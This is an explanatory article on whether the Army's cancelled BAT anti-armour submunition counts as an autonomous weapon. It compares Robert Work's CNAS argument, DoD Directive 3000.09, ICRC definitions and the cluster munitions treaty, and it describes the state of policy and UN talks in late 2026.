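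The Army kept "Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (BAT)" as the title of a budget line long after BAT was cancelled. By 2004 the line was also paying for an ATACMS with a warhead for destroying buried bunkers. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed Martin was looking for work of this kind to keep the missile programme going after the cancellation. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $25 million under the same line to correct faults in a new ATACMS prototype, work unrelated to BAT.

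## Was BAT an autonomous weapon, and how is it used in the debate about them?

Whether BAT was an autonomous weapon depends on whether choosing a column of tanks counts as choosing the target. Under the Pentagon's 2012 policy it generally does, so BAT would probably have been a "semi-autonomous" weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looks at what the weapon does by itself, and by that standard BAT was autonomous. The Pentagon never had to decide, because it had no policy on autonomous weapons until nine years after the Army gave BAT up.

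### Robert Work's classification

The fullest known use of BAT as a precedent is in Work's 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which proposes principles for using weapons with autonomous functions. Work argues that the US military has used such weapons for eighty years, and that once a person has deliberately ordered a lawful attack, nobody needs to supervise every step that follows.

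He places BAT among what he calls two-stage fire-and-forget munitions, because a carrier first brings the submunitions to the target group. The paper's only two sentences about BAT itself describe a missile with six submunitions and a range of 190 miles. Those are the figures for Block IIA, the version that never reached production.

Work calls these weapons semi-autonomous. The term comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, or Directive 3000.09 for short, which sets the Pentagon's policy on the subject. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Two of its definitions matter here:

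- An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator.
- A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The label matters because senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the forces receive them, while semi-autonomous weapons generally go through the ordinary process.

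If the directive defined only autonomous weapons, BAT would look like one, since it could select and attack a tank with no further help. Work bases his case on the words "specific target groups". He acknowledges in a note that some people think a weapon like BAT conflicts with the policy because the operator never selects the individual vehicles. Work replies that the directive explicitly mentions groups, so once a person has approved an attack on a group, the weapon may destroy any target within it.

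This is a convincing reading of the text. Work was deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, while the directive was in force, and Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted it, commented on Work's paper. But it is one former official's view of a weapon the Army had cancelled long before.

### Does choosing the column count as choosing the target?

Work assumes that BAT would find the vehicles the operator had chosen. That was likely but far from certain, because BAT was given only an area to search and the column kept moving until BAT arrived.

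The directive partly addresses this problem by treating a homing weapon that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon. A BAT fired at a column on an otherwise empty road, minutes after a radar aircraft had located the column, would fit the definition, but one fired into an area with other traffic on the basis of an old report might not.

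A column that can move five kilometres in ten minutes could by then be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would usually reduce that area, but other vehicles would be using the same roads.

The 2001 test in which BATs hit only a stationary column shows how the weapon could attack the wrong group. If a wartime operator had selected only the moving column nearby, the BATs would have hit only vehicles that nobody had chosen.

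The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the Navy fielded in the early 1980s, also causes trouble for Work's classification, because he describes it as autonomous. Its crew fired it towards an enemy ship whose direction and approximate range they knew. If the missile did not find the ship, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. BAT did much the same with tanks. People sent it after a particular column, and it searched because the column had moved. If searching made the Tomahawk autonomous, it is hard to see why BAT was not.

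Work could answer that BAT's search was much shorter, since BAT had no engine and could only glide. But this is a difference of degree, and the directive does not specify how long or wide a search must be for a weapon to count as autonomous.

He could also say that every long-range weapon has this problem. Whoever fires an unguided rocket has to judge what will be at its aim point when it lands, and nobody calls the rocket autonomous. The comparison is imperfect, because a rocket lands somewhere near its aim point, whereas BAT steered towards any vehicle its sensors accepted within a wide area.

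According to Work, whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. BAT's users would have struggled to meet this standard, given doubts about whether the radar operators or the weapon could tell tanks from other traffic.

### The CBU-105 and LOCAAS

Work's paper covers two other weapons that are useful to compare with BAT. The CBU-105 is an air-dropped bomb that steers itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads called skeets. These are descendants of the Skeet that DARPA tested in Assault Breaker. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a powered weapon for hunting ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and drove away.

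| | CBU-105 | BAT on Block II | LOCAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | A group of vehicles | A column of vehicles | An area to search and the types of target to attack |
| Area covered | 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 17 acres | Wide, but with no clear public figure | 62 square miles |
| Length of the search | Seconds | One unpowered glide | As long as the fuel allows |
| How it detects a target | Laser and infrared | Sound, then infrared | Comparison with a library of approved targets |
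| Work's classification | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| What happened to it | US forces used it in Iraq in 2003 | The Army received a limited number, then cancelled it | Tested successfully but never fielded |

LOCAAS could search about 2,300 times the area the CBU-105 covers. With the CBU-105, very little can change between the bomb's arrival over the vehicles and the skeets' attack, so the operator's choice is still meaningful. Having people approve each shot would also be impractical. Work points out that it would take 40 operators, each with a few seconds to watch one skeet.

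His point is weaker for BAT. Each missile carried only thirteen submunitions, and they spent longer in the air, so a signal to call off the whole attack does not seem absurd. The signal would have needed a radio link, though, and Work notes in discussing LOCAAS that such links add cost and give an enemy something to attack.

According to Work, LOCAAS never entered service because the Pentagon's leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. Yet LOCAAS would attack only something that matched its target library, a safeguard that the public descriptions of BAT do not mention. The Pentagon held LOCAAS back while the Army was planning to buy nearly 20,000 BATs. The most likely justification for the difference is that BAT began its search near vehicles that people had already found.

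That justification would have been weaker for the improved BAT. Like LOCAAS, it was meant to hunt missile launchers, and the Army wanted it to do so even when their positions were only roughly known. Block IIA would have carried the improved BAT, so the figures in Work's paper are for the version that is hardest to call semi-autonomous.

### Definitions that look at the weapon

Governments have never agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, compares the main proposals. They give very different answers for BAT:

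| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Would BAT count? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | It can select and engage targets without further intervention | Probably not, if an operator had selected the column |
| ICRC | It controls its own "critical functions": selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking targets | Yes |
| Reaching Critical Will, a campaign group | It operates without meaningful human control over where, how and against whom or what it acts | Arguably, since people chose the area and BAT chose the vehicle |
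| United Kingdom, 2011 | It understands "higher level intent" | No |
| China, 2018 | It meets five conditions, including that nobody can stop it and that it learns beyond human expectations | No, because it did not learn |

The British and Chinese definitions exclude almost every weapon ever built. Wyatt considers the British definition unrealistic and points out that China could support a ban on weapons that fit its narrow definition while continuing to develop others.

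The ICRC's approach is more useful for judging BAT. In its May 2021 position paper, the ICRC describes an autonomous weapon as one whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. This was true of an ATACMS crew, who knew roughly where the column would be but not which thirteen vehicles the BATs would attack.

"Meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, is harder to apply because its supporters disagree about what it requires. Wyatt cites the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who thought that an autonomous police weapon could still be under such control if a person had authorised the specific target and the specific use of force, even if the weapon did not fire immediately. BAT would fail this test, since nobody authorised an attack on any particular vehicle. In a 2019 report quoted by Work, the ICRC sets a stricter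 requirement, calling human supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". BAT would fail this too, since as far as is known it allowed neither.

Critics usually object that these broad definitions would cover weapons that armed forces have accepted for decades. Work gives several examples. CAPTOR, an American mine fielded in 1979, lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and fired a torpedo at any hostile one it detected. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had automatic modes since the 1980s, for raids too large for people to handle. The CBU-105 would also count.

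This is a good argument against banning everything that fits the definition, but the ICRC does not propose that. Its 2021 paper recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For the rest, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and circumstances of use. BAT would have done well on some of these, since it attacked armoured vehicles and searched only briefly, but badly on supervision and on any rule that kept it away from civilian traffic.

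The eighty years of experience that Work cites are also less relevant to BAT than they appear, because many of his examples, such as the Sidewinder air-to-air missile and laser-guided bombs, home in on one target that a person has chosen. Their record is poor evidence that a weapon can safely choose among several vehicles by itself.

### The rules in late 2026

Neither the Pentagon nor the United Nations had settled these questions by early December 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. A week after the memorandum, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision that shortened testing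 or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The UN-backed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that most countries had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

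### Would the cluster munitions treaty have banned BAT?

An existing treaty already has a rule about submunitions that find their own targets. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which countries adopted in 2008, bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
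- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each can also deactivate itself electronically.

The treaty postdates BAT, and the United States has not joined it, so the following is an inference from the treaty's wording and BAT's published specifications, not a legal ruling.

BAT's published weight of 44 pounds is 19.96 kilograms, only about 40 grams under the 20-kilogram limit. If that figure is rounded, the actual weight could have been slightly over the limit, and the ban would not have applied to BAT.

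If BAT was under the limit, Block II would have been a banned cluster munition because it carried 13 submunitions. Block IIA, with six, would have met the exemption's conditions on number and single targets, and also on minimum weight, assuming the improved BAT weighed about the same as the original. Whether it would have been exempt depends on whether it had the required self-destruction and deactivation features, which is unclear from the public descriptions. The CBU-105's 40 skeets are enough to disqualify it from the exemption.

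The treaty counts a submunition's ability to find its own target in its favour, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons object to the same ability. The two views are compatible because they compare the weapon with different alternatives. A submunition that attacks one vehicle is less dangerous to civilians than hundreds of bomblets scattered over a field, some of which will fail to explode. It is also under less human control than a missile aimed at a vehicle a person has identified.

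### What kind of precedent is BAT?

It is unclear how many other writers on autonomous weapons use BAT as an example. Even in Work's paper it is a minor example, and he cites only the Federation of American Scientists page for it. CSIS discusses the definition of an autonomous weapon at length without mentioning BAT, using examples from Ukraine and Russia. A search for BAT may also turn up a different weapon that Work's paper includes, the Navy's SWOD-9 BAT, a radar-guided glide bomb from 1945.

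BAT was never used in war, so it can't serve as evidence that weapons of this kind are safe there. Work writes that weapons with autonomous functions have proved "effective, reliable, and safe in combat". Of his two examples of two-stage weapons, only the CBU-105 could support this claim, and he gives no figures for how many of its skeets hit the wrong target.

The cancellation also gives opponents of autonomous weapons little support, since budget pressure and poor test results are enough to explain it. If Work is right about LOCAAS, it is a much better example of a weapon the military held back because it might attack the wrong target.

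BAT is more useful as evidence of what American officials were willing to buy. The Army spent nearly two decades developing a weapon that would choose its own target vehicle. Auditors, testers and congressional committees repeatedly examined the programme, and their published objections concerned its cost, its reliability and whether the Army still needed it.

However, the lack of objections to BAT's autonomy is weak evidence of approval. The programme was secret in its early years, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, more than a decade after the Army cancelled BAT. Few of BAT's reviewers would have had reason to ask whether choosing a column was the same as choosing a target.
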